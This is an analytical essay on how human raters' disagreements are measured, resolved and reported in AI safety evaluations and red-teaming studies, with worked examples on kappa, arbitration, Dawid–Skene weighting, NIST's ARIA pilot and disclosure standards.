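Many of the 1,600 scores must also have been easy. A text about poisoning someone raises no question of software piracy or election interference, so everyone will give those principles a 1, and pooling all the principles lets such scores raise the agreement. The effect can be large. In the drug-discovery study, the experts had a kappa of 0.54 when the team pooled four qualities, but the four separate kappas averaged only about 0.3. Pooling raises agreement for the human pairs as well as the judges, so it doesn't explain the judges' lead, but it makes both look more reliable than they would on any one difficult principle.

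With only three people, one unusual rater could produce most of the gap between the judge–human average and the human average. That person would be in two of the three human pairs but only two of the six judge–human pairs. Suppose the other two people and both judges all agree with one another at a kappa of 0.75, and everyone agrees with the unusual rater at 0.56. The human average is then 0.62, as published for reasoning, and the judge–human average is 0.69, close to the published 0.71. Yet the judges are no better than the two ordinary raters. The averages can't rule this out, but the agreement for each pair, which Li and colleagues also publish, could show whether one rater was unusual.

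The 80 texts can show that these judges didn't disagree badly with these three people, a test that a judge like OpenAI Moderation, with its kappa of 0.21, would probably have failed. They can't show that the judges are better than people, or equally good on all 20 principles. Li and colleagues went on to use the judges on about 41,000 prompts for each of 15 models, more than a million pieces of text, most of them harmless. The 80 texts were a deliberate mix of failures and safe cases, so they provide little evidence of how often the judges raise false alarms on ordinary text, which matters a great deal when real failures are rare. They could also miss a consistent error. If a judge consistently misread a kind of response that made up 2% of the total, a random sample of 80 would have a one in five chance of containing no examples of it.

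## How disagreements between raters are resolved

If two of three raters call a response unsafe and the third calls it safe, an evaluator who has to publish a failure rate or decide whether to release the model usually needs one label for it. The evaluator can count votes, ask the raters to discuss it, bring in another person, or estimate which rater is more likely to be right. These methods can produce different labels for the same response, and each loses different information about the disagreement.

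### Measuring agreement first

Whichever procedure evaluators choose, they should calculate agreement from the ratings people gave before it began. Artstein (2012) states in lecture slides that raters must work independently for reliability to be measured. If raters have already discussed the text, matching labels may only show that one persuaded the other.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026), at least two people recorded how each of 41 research papers described its human annotation. Their entries matched 79.2% of the time, with an average alpha of 0.585. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and gave any they couldn't settle to a third person. This process would have left no disagreements in the final labels, so only the earlier figures measure reliability.

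Some teams make raters revise their labels until agreement is high enough. For *PsyGUARD* (2024), a system for detecting suicide risk in counselling, three annotators labelled text in 27 batches, and the researchers sent back any batch with a Fleiss' kappa below 0.6 until it passed. The revision may well have corrected mistakes, but it also guaranteed a passing kappa, so only the kappa from the first attempt measures independent agreement.

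The record of original labels also has to be complete. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents, reports that its raters agreed 89.83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.867, before a third reviewer settled the disputes. But when the log showed no disagreement about an entry, the researchers copied the final label to both raters, so any unlogged disagreement counts as agreement. Saving each label when the rater submits it avoids this problem.

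A study can hold a calibration session before the main ratings and still measure reliability, provided that raters work alone afterwards. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three people scored five practice sessions without seeing each other's ratings, met to discuss their differences, and then scored the 209 sessions of the main batch in randomised order. They didn't change the rubric, and they recorded what they had agreed only in informal notes. A new team using the same rubric without that meeting might agree less.

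*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, admitted annotators to the main task only if they matched at least 80% of the reference labels in a pilot round. This keeps out people who misunderstood the task, but it can also keep out people who understood it and disagreed with the researchers. The agreement figure for the main task covers only the annotators who passed the pilot.

### Majority votes and averages

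A majority vote takes little effort, and anyone with the individual labels can check it. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes that more sophisticated methods can produce better labels but that majority voting is often hard to beat. The main drawback of majority voting is that the final label doesn't show how close the vote was. For *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a collection of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, twelve annotators marked passages as claims, premises or neither. They were unanimous on about 30% of the passages, and were split but reached a majority on about two thirds. The final labels look the same for both groups, but readers can tell them apart because the researchers also released every original label.

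The result of a majority vote can depend on whether raters vote on a whole output or on each part of it. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task. Five people reviewed 100 agent runs and marked each action they considered out of bounds. A run failed if a majority of reviewers marked at least one action in it. Suppose three reviewers each mark a different action and the other two mark none. The run fails by three votes to two, although only one reviewer objected to each of those actions. It would have passed if the reviewers had voted on each action separately.

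With an even number of raters or more than two categories, there may be no majority. Evaluators sometimes discard items without one, which removes some of the hardest cases, so the failure rate is measured on an easier set. Asking one more rater costs more but keeps those items in the set.

Averages suit severity scores because they can reflect a minority's concern. If three raters give a response 2, 2 and 5, the average is 3, while a majority vote on whether it scored at least 4 would classify it as safe and discard the 5. However, three scores of 3 also average 3. Publishing the highest and lowest scores as well would distinguish a response that every rater found moderately harmful from one that a single rater found dangerous.

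### Discussion and senior adjudicators

Discussion helps raters correct slips, but raters can also concede because a colleague is more confident or senior. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' annotators ranged from professors to master's students, and a student might give way to a professor without being convinced. Readers can't tell from the agreed label whether a rater was persuaded or simply deferred. One remedy is to have raters privately label the item again after the discussion and explain any change.

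A senior adjudicator settles disputes faster and may apply the rubric more consistently, but one person's standard then decides every contested case. In the earlier example, two raters labelled 100 responses, agreed that 2 were unsafe and disagreed about 8. A lenient adjudicator could clear all 8 and report a failure rate of 2%, while a strict one could report 10%. The evaluator should publish that range alongside the adjudicated rate.

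### Arbitration in STAR

In arbitration, another rater judges the disputed item and may also read the earlier raters' reasons. A well-known example in red teaming is *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study that collected 8,360 conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot break a rule. Their instructions specified the rule, how aggressive to be, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group to target.

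Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale: the chatbot definitely broke the rule, probably broke it, probably did not, or definitely did not. They also explained their ratings in writing. Medical professionals and fact-checkers handled the rules that needed their expertise, and the researchers tried to have attacks on a demographic group rated by members of that group.

In Weidinger and colleagues' red teaming study, if two annotators' ratings were two or more points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and explanation. The instructions asked arbitrators for their honest opinion and promised that the annotators would not learn the decision. The researchers kept all three ratings. They wanted to preserve the information in disagreements, but they also thought that red teaming had to end in a clear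 safety recommendation.

Their arbitration rule covered every pair of opposite verdicts except one. Conversations that one annotator rated "probably broke" and another rated "probably did not break" never went to an arbitrator, because those ratings are only one point apart. An evaluator who plans to publish a yes-or-no failure rate should send all opposite verdicts to arbitration.

Alpha was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to broken or not broken. They don't say whether these figures include arbitrators' ratings, which were not independent. On a yes-or-no question, an arbitrator always agrees with one of two opposed annotators, so including arbitrators' ratings raises alpha whatever the arbitrators decide. If the 0.47 includes them and a fifth of the conversations went to arbitration, alpha for the original pairs would be about 0.42.

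Weidinger and colleagues also compared annotators who belonged to the targeted group with those who didn't. In-group annotators marked rules as broken in 45% of cases. For out-group annotators, the text gives 30%, but the table beside it gives 39% and one in the appendix gives 38%. The 30% is almost certainly a mistake, because out-group annotators marked the hate speech and stereotypes rules as broken in 41% of cases each, and the combined rate should be about the same. The real gap is therefore probably 4 to 6 percentage points, not 15. The combined difference was statistically significant, but when the researchers split the results by rule, only the difference on hate speech (50% against 41%) was significant.

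This gap matters for arbitration because the researchers also matched arbitrators to targeted groups. They argue that affected communities have a more legitimate say about offences against them, which is reasonable. But in choosing arbitrators, they also chose whose standard should prevail, and another evaluator who copies the procedure will have to make that choice too.

The evidence about arbitration is qualitative. Weidinger and colleagues read a random sample of conversations and explanations, and found that most arbitrators weighed both sides. In one conversation about racism, the chatbot wrote, "Remember that not all white women are racist." One annotator objected that a chatbot shouldn't call anyone racist because of race or gender. The arbitrator accepted that principle but decided the sentence refuted the user's stereotype and didn't break the rule.

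Unlike a vote count, the explanations also show which parts of the rules need rewriting. Raters disagreed about whether a fictional story can "promote" a stereotype, whether a disclaimer excuses what follows it, and whether bull riding counts as a dangerous activity.

But thoughtful explanations don't establish the abstract's claim that arbitration makes labels more reliable. The paper doesn't report how many conversations went to arbitration or how often arbitrators sided with the stricter annotator. Most importantly, nobody gave the same dispute to two arbitrators to see whether they would agree.

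### Whether a second adjudicator would agree

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested adjudication on factual errors in chatbots' medical answers. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers first marked the sections of each answer that they thought contained errors. GPT-5 then searched for errors separately. Adjudicators received 834 sections, and on nearly all of them the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. A medical expert and a fact-checker ruled on each section, and some sections went to two adjudicators of the same kind.

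| | Two medical experts | Two fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections judged by both | 114 | 203 |
| Both found an error | 90 | 118 |
| Both found no error | 2 | 19 |
| Disagreed | 22 | 66 |
| Percent agreement | 81% | 67% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Agreement on "no error" | 15% | 37% |

The fact-checkers' alpha and the last row are calculated from the counts. Alpha is low partly because adjudicators mostly saw suspected errors, so they rarely gave a "no error" verdict. But the last row shows that when one medical expert cleared a section, the other also cleared it only 15% of the time, so a single expert's "no error" verdict is weak evidence. The adjudicators' profession mattered too, since medical experts and fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 73% of sections.

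This isn't a direct test of STAR, because the adjudicators judged medical facts rather than hate speech, and their agreement on undisputed sections is unknown. Still, I expect disputes about facts to be easier to settle than disputes about what a story promotes.

The order in which adjudicators see the evidence also matters. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts judged each section before reading the earlier comments, then revised their judgment. Some who had first found no error changed their minds. A comment can point out a real mistake or persuade an expert that a correct section is wrong. Recording both judgments lets researchers examine each change. STAR's arbitrators read the explanations before rating anything, so researchers can't measure how much the explanations swayed them.

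A procedure that reviews only disagreements also misses the errors that every rater overlooked. The first annotators were unanimous on 1,339 sections and marked only six of those as errors. GPT-5 flagged 389 sections that would not otherwise have reached an adjudicator. Only 2% of GPT-5's flags were correct when Cecil and Freedman treated the annotators' unanimous labels as the truth, but 90% were correct when they added the medical experts' rulings. The 90% is inflated because GPT-5 helped choose the sections and the experts read its comments, but the 2% was clearly far too low. A red team should therefore send its adjudicator a random sample of unanimous responses as well as the disputed ones.

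### Weighting votes by accuracy

A majority vote ignores differences in raters' accuracy and how common unsafe responses are. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model in 1979 that accounts for both and gives each item a probability instead of a label.

Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe, and each of three raters catches 80% of unsafe responses and clears 90% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, 1,000 responses will divide on average like this:

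| Votes for "unsafe" | Unsafe responses | Safe responses | Probability that the response is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.9 | 98% |
| 2 | 38.4 | 24.3 | 61% |
| 1 | 9.6 | 218.7 | 4% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 656.1 | 0.1% |

In this example, 100 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, and each of three raters independently flags 80% of the unsafe responses and 10% of the safe ones. The expected number of unsafe responses flagged by exactly two raters is 100 × 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4, where the 3 counts the possible dissenters. The expected number of safe ones is 900 × 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 24.3. The probability that a response flagged by exactly two raters is unsafe is therefore 38.4 / 62.7, or 61%. A majority vote would label all of these responses unsafe and be wrong about more than a third of them. The probability would be 93% if half of all responses were unsafe, and 22% if only 2% were.

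The result also depends on which raters cast which votes. Suppose rater C is less accurate than A and B, catching 60% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagging 30% of safe ones. If A and B say "unsafe" and C says "safe", the probability that the response is unsafe is 80%. If A and C say "unsafe" and B says "safe", the probability is 28%, so the model would label the response safe despite the majority vote.

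Evaluators rarely know these error rates, so the model estimates them from the ratings. It can start by treating the majority labels as correct and calculating how often each rater matches them. It then uses the error rates to calculate how probable each label is for each response, and uses those probabilities to recalculate the error rates. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. A rater who often contradicts the others ends up with less influence.

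Agreement between raters can be misleading when they share errors. Suppose each rater still wrongly flags 10% of safe responses, but all three now share half of those mistakes, perhaps because the rubric doesn't cover fiction. All three then flag about 45 safe responses in every 1,000, compared with 0.9 before. A response with a unanimous "unsafe" vote now has only a 53% probability of being unsafe.

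Fitted to these ratings, the model would estimate that 13.9% of responses are unsafe, when the true share is 10%, and that each rater catches 88% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags only 5% of safe ones. It would give the unanimous ratings a probability above 99% of being correct. Because the model estimates accuracy only from the raters' agreement, it can't detect their shared mistakes, which make them look more accurate than they are.

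With three raters and two categories, the data can't show whether the raters' errors are independent. The eight possible patterns of votes give seven independent counts, and the model has seven unknowns: the share of unsafe responses and two error rates per rater. It can therefore fit many sets of ratings perfectly, including these. With only two raters, there are more unknowns than counts, so the model can't estimate the error rates without further assumptions. Four raters give 15 counts for nine unknowns, which allows some check on independence. Checking a random sample against outside evidence, such as a chemist's opinion on whether instructions would work, is better.

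### Calibration in NIST's ARIA pilot

The US standards agency NIST tried calibration in the pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme that tests AI applications with human users. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot's report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Testers tried, for example, to get plot spoilers from a television assistant, as a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. Annotators then judged whether each application had violated its guardrail by revealing prohibited content or withholding permitted content.

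The report, published by NIST (2025) in November, gives separate counts for judgments before and after calibration.

| Guardrail violated? | Not calibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | none listed |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Calibration seems to have lowered the violation rate a lot or hardly at all, depending on which earlier judgments are counted. Before calibration, 29% of the yes-or-no answers were "yes", but only 19% of all judgments were. Of the calibrated judgments, 18% were "yes".

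Neither comparison shows the effect of calibration. The 267 calibrated judgments can't cover all 508 dialogues, and the tables don't show which ones they cover. If the calibrated set contained fewer red-team attacks or difficult cases, the rate could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. The uncertain answers may have become "yes" or "no", or the researchers may have left those dialogues out. To measure the effect, NIST would need to match each annotator's judgments of the same dialogue before and after calibration and count the changes in each direction.

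The programme's design document, by Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), set out an unusual rule for disagreements. Annotators would try to reach consensus in a formal review. If they couldn't, NIST would keep their answers separate rather than take a majority vote, so that the reasons for the disagreement stayed visible. The calibrated table has no row for unresolved cases, so it doesn't show whether any remained.

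NIST combined annotators' judgments with testers' opinions in a risk index from 0 to 10. The meal-planning application scored 6.30 on scripted prompts, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in ordinary use. The index takes the highest of the three scores, whereas their average is 4.16. Taking the highest score stops good results from hiding a bad one, but it also gives a small or unreliably rated test a lot of influence. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the high scores on scripted prompts came from small samples. It does not rank the models, partly because the index doesn't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

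### Keeping every rating

Researchers who leave ratings separate, as NIST planned to do with unresolved cases, don't have to decide whether a disagreement is error or information, and others can later apply whichever procedure they prefer. Storing the ratings costs almost nothing, but collecting enough of them to describe a spread of opinion is expensive. If two of three raters call a response unsafe, the share of all similar raters who would do so could be from 9% to 99% (a 95% interval). If 80 of 120 do, the range is about 58% to 75%. This is why DICES has so many raters per conversation. Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation tasks use only three to five.

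Developers who keep every rating still have to decide how to act on disagreements, such as whether to block a response that two thirds of raters consider unsafe. They also keep raters' careless mistakes, so some apparent minority views will be errors.

### Matching the procedure to the decision

When a developer is deciding whether a model is safe enough to launch, missing a dangerous response is usually worse than rereading a harmless one. The table applies three voting rules to the earlier example of 1,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe, again assuming that raters make errors independently.

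| Votes needed to flag a response | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 244 | 34.3% |
| Two | 90 | 25 | 11.5% |
| Three | 51 | 1 | 5.2% |

A sensible gate would flag a response on a single vote and send all 343 flagged responses to an adjudicator with the relevant expertise. If clearing a dangerous response could have severe consequences, two adjudicators should have to clear it independently, because Cecil and Freedman's medical experts rarely agreed on "no error."

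The one-vote rule would be a poor way to estimate a failure rate for publication, since it more than triples the true 10%. A majority vote comes much closer, and adding up the Dawid–Skene probabilities gives 10% on average if the method's assumptions hold. To compare models, the evaluator should fix one rule in advance and use the same raters for every model. They should also report the rate under at least one other rule, so readers can see whether the ranking depends on the rule.

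An evaluator who wants to map contested cases should keep every rating and explanation and not assign final labels. A policy team can use the map to find questions that its rules leave open, such as whether fiction can promote a stereotype. Arbitrators' explanations are especially useful for this, even if another arbitrator would have decided differently. Once the team has answered those questions in the rubric, new raters should label the responses from scratch, because the old labels were based on the earlier rubric.

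## What studies report and what makes a result defensible

Readers can check an evaluator's raters, coefficient and voting rule only if the evaluator publishes them. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced language datasets to see how often researchers do this. Of the 298 papers in which people had written or labelled the data, 156 (52%) gave some measure of agreement.

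None of the papers gave a confidence interval for its agreement figure. When researchers measured agreement on only part of a dataset, they used 200 items or fewer half of the time. About half of the agreement figures appeared without any comment on whether they were good or bad. Another quarter or so came with a loose description, and some papers called values below 0.3 "reasonable". For 46% of the labelling datasets, Klie and colleagues couldn't tell how the researchers had combined several people's labels into one.

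Klie and colleagues think these counts make the field look better than it is, because their sample consists of popular datasets from leading conferences. The sample also ends in 2022, before most chatbot evaluation began. One author coded all the papers, in several passes that took more than 100 hours, so the review has no agreement figure. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had coders do similar work in pairs, and the coders often disagreed at first. A second coder would therefore probably have changed some of Klie and colleagues' counts, but is very unlikely to have changed the finding that confidence intervals were absent.

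Klie and colleagues also describe TACRED, a dataset for training software to recognise relations between the people and organisations in a text. Its creators inspected 300 labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Sample size can't be the main explanation for the gap, because if the 300 were a random sample, the 95% interval is only about 4% to 10%. The two groups must have differed in what they counted as an error or in how carefully they looked. Klie and colleagues cite the case as a reason to inspect larger samples, but a second inspector would have been more useful.

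### Reviews closer to AI evaluation

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people graded medical answers from language models, nearly always including ChatGPT. They use "reliability" to mean how far the model can be trusted, not how far raters agree. Consistency, one of its six components, covers whether the model contradicts itself or changes its answer when asked again. Yang and colleagues didn't collect agreement statistics, so the review doesn't show how many of the 71 studies reported any.

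The review does show how small the panels were. Adding up its categories, 22 studies used one or two raters, 25 used three to five, and 21 used six or more. (The other three didn't describe their raters fully.) The group with one or two raters includes both studies that could have measured agreement, because they had two raters, and studies that couldn't, because they had one. Five studies didn't define the qualities that their raters scored. Others used the same word for different qualities. For example, "usefulness" meant relevance in one study and completeness or clarity in another. The limitation that the studies mentioned most often was the subjectivity of human evaluation.

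Studies that check model judges against people instead report too many statistics with too little explanation. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a survey of 24 papers, found that researchers rarely state how they handled ties, invalid outputs or cases where the judge declined to answer. These choices can change the reported agreement a lot. If a judge gives no usable verdict on 10 of 100 responses and matches the human label on 81 of the other 90, its agreement is 90% if the researchers drop the 10 and 81% if they count them as misses.

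The survey also points out that much of what researchers report is redundant. For yes-or-no labels, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal. All five are 0.29 for the two raters in the earlier example who agreed on 92 of 100 responses, so listing them separately in a table provides no more evidence than listing one.

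There is less evidence on red teaming, partly because few red-teaming papers use human raters, as Wan and colleagues found. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* is based on interviews with 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, which is too few to say how common any practice is. But the interviews suggest that reporting is uneven partly because practitioners from different disciplines see red teaming differently, some as open-ended exploration and others as classification. Someone exploring for new kinds of failure has little reason to calculate kappa, but leaving it out becomes a problem when the results are turned into a success rate.

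### What official guidance asks for

None of the main official texts requires evaluators to publish an agreement figure. Two of them come from NIST and cover benchmarks that a computer can score. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments by the end of March. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. Adoption is voluntary, and NIST expects to write more voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation.

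In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish an AI model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included. The second figure needs a wider interval because a different set of questions would have given a different score. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the document, their statistical model also separates the variation in scores due to differences between questions from the variation due to the AI model's inconsistency on the same question.

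Analyses of human ratings also need to distinguish between the raters who took part and similar raters in general. An evaluator could add a term for each rater's strictness to the statistical model, much as Ford and colleagues did for their harm ratings.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published advice for outside organisations that test AI models. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* says that evaluators who use automated scoring should validate it "against human judgements on a representative sample". It doesn't say how many people should supply those judgements, so one rater would apparently be enough. It adds that evaluators "may also consider" using several judges or rubrics and computing agreement between raters, and that they should report results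 with an interval or another measure of uncertainty.

The network's document excludes red teaming, tests that need expert graders and the interpretation of results. Disagreement between raters matters most in these areas. The network also leaves open what evaluators should prioritize if they can't do everything, which is probably the question a small evaluator most wants answered.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring an agreement figure. The European Commission released it in July 2025, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to standards for testing their most capable models. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, these evaluations must demonstrate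 internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

The Code's glossary lists ways a company may show internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate in the test setting. One is to avoid biased labelling when people rate the outputs, for example "through blinding or reporting inter-annotator agreement". Reporting agreement is only an example, so a company that blinded its raters could leave it out. But the two aren't substitutes, because blinding stops raters from favouring a model they recognise without showing whether they agree, and agreement can be high among raters who all favour the same model.

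The Code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, but it doesn't specify whether the same conditions include the same raters. If they do, a company can pass by recounting its old labels; otherwise it needs a second panel, which is a far harder test.

Signatories must also tell the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, how they scored each evaluation, and must supply at least five random examples of inputs and outputs. If a model fails 6% of the time, there is a 73% chance that five random examples will include no failures, so the AI Office would have to use its right to request more examples before it could check the ratings. The public may see only a summary, and in some cases may not see one.

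NIST's report on its own ARIA pilot is an example of how agreement can go unreported when nobody has to publish it. According to the annotation appendix, four annotators assessed risks, and the counts average slightly fewer than two assessments per dialogue. The appendix doesn't give the number of dialogues that two people assessed or how often they gave the same answer.

### Two reports of the same failure rate

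Suppose two evaluators each test 1,000 responses from the same chatbot, and both report that 6% are unsafe. In Report A, one person labelled every response. In Report B, three people labelled every response without seeing each other's labels, and the evaluator had announced beforehand that the majority label would count.

| Raters who said "unsafe" | Responses in Report B |
|---|---|
| Three | 36 |
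| Two | 24 |
| One | 50 |
| None | 890 |

All three raters called 36 responses unsafe, and two of the three called another 24 unsafe, so the majority label was unsafe for 60 responses. Fleiss' kappa is 0.61, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.69. When one rater called a response unsafe, another did so 64% of the time. Individually, the raters called 5.0%, 6.4% and 9.2% of responses unsafe. The evaluator publishes all of these figures and the individual labels, while Report A gives only the 6% and the number of responses.

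| Challenge | Answer from Report A | Answer from Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Another 1,000 responses could have given a different rate | Readers can work out an interval of 4.7% to 7.6% | The same interval, published |
| The rater was too strict | None | The rate was 5.0% to 9.2%, depending on the rater |
| Some of the "unsafe" responses are harmless | One person thought otherwise | All three raters flagged 36 of the 60 |
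| The evaluator picked a convenient voting rule | There were no votes | The evaluator chose the rule in advance, and other rules give 3.6% or 11% |
| Another team of raters would disagree | None | Partial, since there were only three raters |
| The rubric measures the wrong thing | None | None from the agreement figures |

The main advantage of Report B is that, unlike Report A, it limits how far a developer or a critic can dispute the failure rate. A developer who wins the dispute over all 24 two-to-one responses brings the rate down to 3.6%. To get it lower, the developer has to show that all three raters were wrong about the same response. A critic who thinks the evaluator was too lenient can point to the 50 responses that one rater flagged, and could argue for a rate of up to 11%.

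Report B also looks weaker at first because it gives critics more to use. If a customer's contract requires a failure rate below 5%, the chatbot misses that requirement when a majority vote decides which responses count as failures, but meets it when the vote must be unanimous. Report A gives the customer a single clear answer only because it relied on one rater.

Even Report B is weak evidence about other raters. The three individual rates average 6.9%. If the raters were a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% interval for the pool's average rate would run from about 2% to 12%. This interval is much wider than the one from sampling responses, and labelling another thousand responses would hardly narrow it. The evaluator can defend 6% as this panel's result under this rule, but should be more careful about claiming that any competent panel would have found it.

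Report A could still be closer to the truth, even though its result is harder to defend. If the unsafe responses are instructions for making a poison and the only rater is a toxicologist, that rater may well be more accurate than three non-experts. But readers can't check how accurate the toxicologist's labels are without having another toxicologist rate the responses.

### The minimum to publish

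Each challenge in the table needs a particular piece of information to answer it. An evaluator who publishes a failure rate based on human ratings should therefore publish at least:

- how they chose the responses, how many there were, and how many received more than one label
- how many raters there were, what they knew about the subject, whether they had helped to write the rubric, and what they could see while rating
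- the full rubric, including what raters should do when both answers seem reasonable, which as Guerdan and colleagues showed can change the result
- the number of responses with each split of votes, counted before any discussion
- agreement on "unsafe" and a kappa or alpha, with its exact name and an interval
- each rater's own failure rate, the rule behind the published rate, and the rate under at least one other rule
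- the individual labels, with the responses themselves if these are safe to release.

Klie and colleagues recommend a similar list for datasets, and also want experts to check a sample of the final labels for errors. They suggest that about 500 items are enough to measure a kappa or alpha of 0.8 to within 0.05, which works if the labels are balanced. If only 6% of responses are unsafe, the simple formula for kappa gives a margin of error of about 0.12 with 500 responses, so red teams need far more than 500.

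They also advise against using percent agreement as the only measure and against using Landis and Koch's verbal labels. Both seem right, but the choice of coefficient matters much less if the evaluator publishes the counts, because readers can then calculate whichever one they prefer.

If three raters for every response cost too much, Report A could instead have a second person label the 60 flagged responses and a random 200 of the other 940, shuffled together so that the second rater can't tell which are which. Suppose the second rater confirms 45 of the 60 and flags 3 of the 200. Three in 200 scales to about 14 in 940, so the second rater's failure rate over all 1,000 responses would be about 5.9%, with an interval from roughly 4.8% to 8.6%. This takes 260 extra ratings, compared with 2,000 for the two extra raters in Report B, and would answer the complaint about a single strict rater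 fairly well.

Some responses are too dangerous to publish. The evaluator can still release the labels with an ID number for each response, and let an outside auditor read the text. The labels and ID numbers are enough to recalculate every figure above.

### How a good figure can mislead

An evaluator who wants a high agreement figure can usually get one. The table shows what Report B's evaluator could do with the same three raters and the same labels.

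| Choice | Agreement | Published failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa on all 1,000 responses | 0.61 | 6.0% |
| Kappa after adding 100 blatantly unsafe responses to the agreement test only | 0.83 | 6.0% |
| Kappa after discarding the 74 responses with split votes | 1.00 | 3.9% |
| Gwet's AC1 on all 1,000 responses | 0.94 | 6.0% |
| Percent agreement between pairs of raters | 95% | 6.0% |

Adding obvious failures can look like good practice, so it is hard to notice. Evaluators often test agreement on a sample with extra failures because an ordinary sample may contain only a few. Such a sample can show whether raters recognise failures, but the resulting kappa of 0.83 is weak evidence of how well the same raters agreed on the ordinary responses that produced the 6%. The evaluator should publish agreement for those responses separately.

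Discarding responses with split votes does more damage. Klie and colleagues found 29 papers that filtered their data by agreement. Such filtering can be reasonable for training data, where an ambiguous example may do more harm than good. But in a failure-rate estimate, it removes 24 responses that most raters called unsafe and makes the chatbot look a third safer.

Readers can spot these choices if the evaluator publishes the vote counts and explains where the responses came from. This is harder if the raters were co-authors or discussed the items before scoring them, because their votes look the same as independent ones. The best check is to give someone outside the project the written rubric and a random subset of responses. If the outsider agrees with the original raters much less than they agree with each other, the published figure depended on knowledge that isn't in the rubric.

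Checking agreement doesn't help if the raters are applying a bad measure. In some of the studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, clinicians judged whether an answer would be easy for patients to understand. Ten clinicians might agree perfectly and all be wrong, because they already know what the words mean. Asking a few patients to explain the answer in their own words would test whether they understand it, whereas asking more clinicians would raise confidence in a mistaken judgment.

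### When attack success rates can be compared

Readers usually use failure rates to judge whether a model is safer than another one, or safer than it was last year. In *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude that attack success rates generally shouldn't be compared across time, settings or systems. They draw on social science research on when different measurements can meaningfully be compared, and their objection applies even if every rater agrees.

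"Success" can mean different things on different datasets. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports that four widely used datasets define harm in four different ways. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements, harm depends on which outputs people preferred. In AdvBench, it means breaking the model's safety constraints, while HarmBench uses a fixed list of categories such as violence and self-harm. A 6% success rate on AdvBench therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a 6% success rate on HarmBench.

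The reported failure rate also depends on the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that gives an unsafe response to 6% of single attempts will fail at least once in ten attempts 46% of the time. Two red teams using the same raters and rubric could therefore report 6% and 46% for the same model.

More attempts per attack also give raters more chances to make mistakes. If a rater wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, and the red team counts an attack as successful when any of ten responses gets flagged, it will report a success rate of about 26% for a model that never gives an unsafe response. Kappa measured on single responses would not show this. An evaluator who scores attacks this way should have a second rater confirm each flagged response, and should measure agreement on whole attacks.

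A comparison between two models is much easier to defend if the evaluator tests both in one exercise, with the same rubric and the same blinded raters. The network gives similar advice for automated tests. It says the rubric and the graders should always stay the same, but the prompts can differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do.

The attack that works best on one model may fail on another, so a red team that uses identical prompts on both can make the second model look safer than it is. Using the best attack for each model is fairer, but only if the attackers work equally hard on both. An evaluator should at least report the hours or number of attempts spent on each model.

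Comparisons over time are also less reliable once developers know a set of attacks, because they can train their models to refuse those particular requests. A fall from 12% to 6% on last year's attacks may mean that the model is safer in general or only that it has learned to refuse those attacks. Keeping the old responses and having the current raters relabel them would rule out a change in the raters' standards as the cause, but it wouldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

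### What publication still achieves

An evaluator who wants to mislead can publish everything on the list and still hide a discussion between raters or drop awkward responses before counting them. Preregistration makes this harder because the evaluator writes down the plan, including the voting rule and the coefficient, and has it approved before the test begins. The network's document calls preregistration best practice but mentions it only in the glossary.

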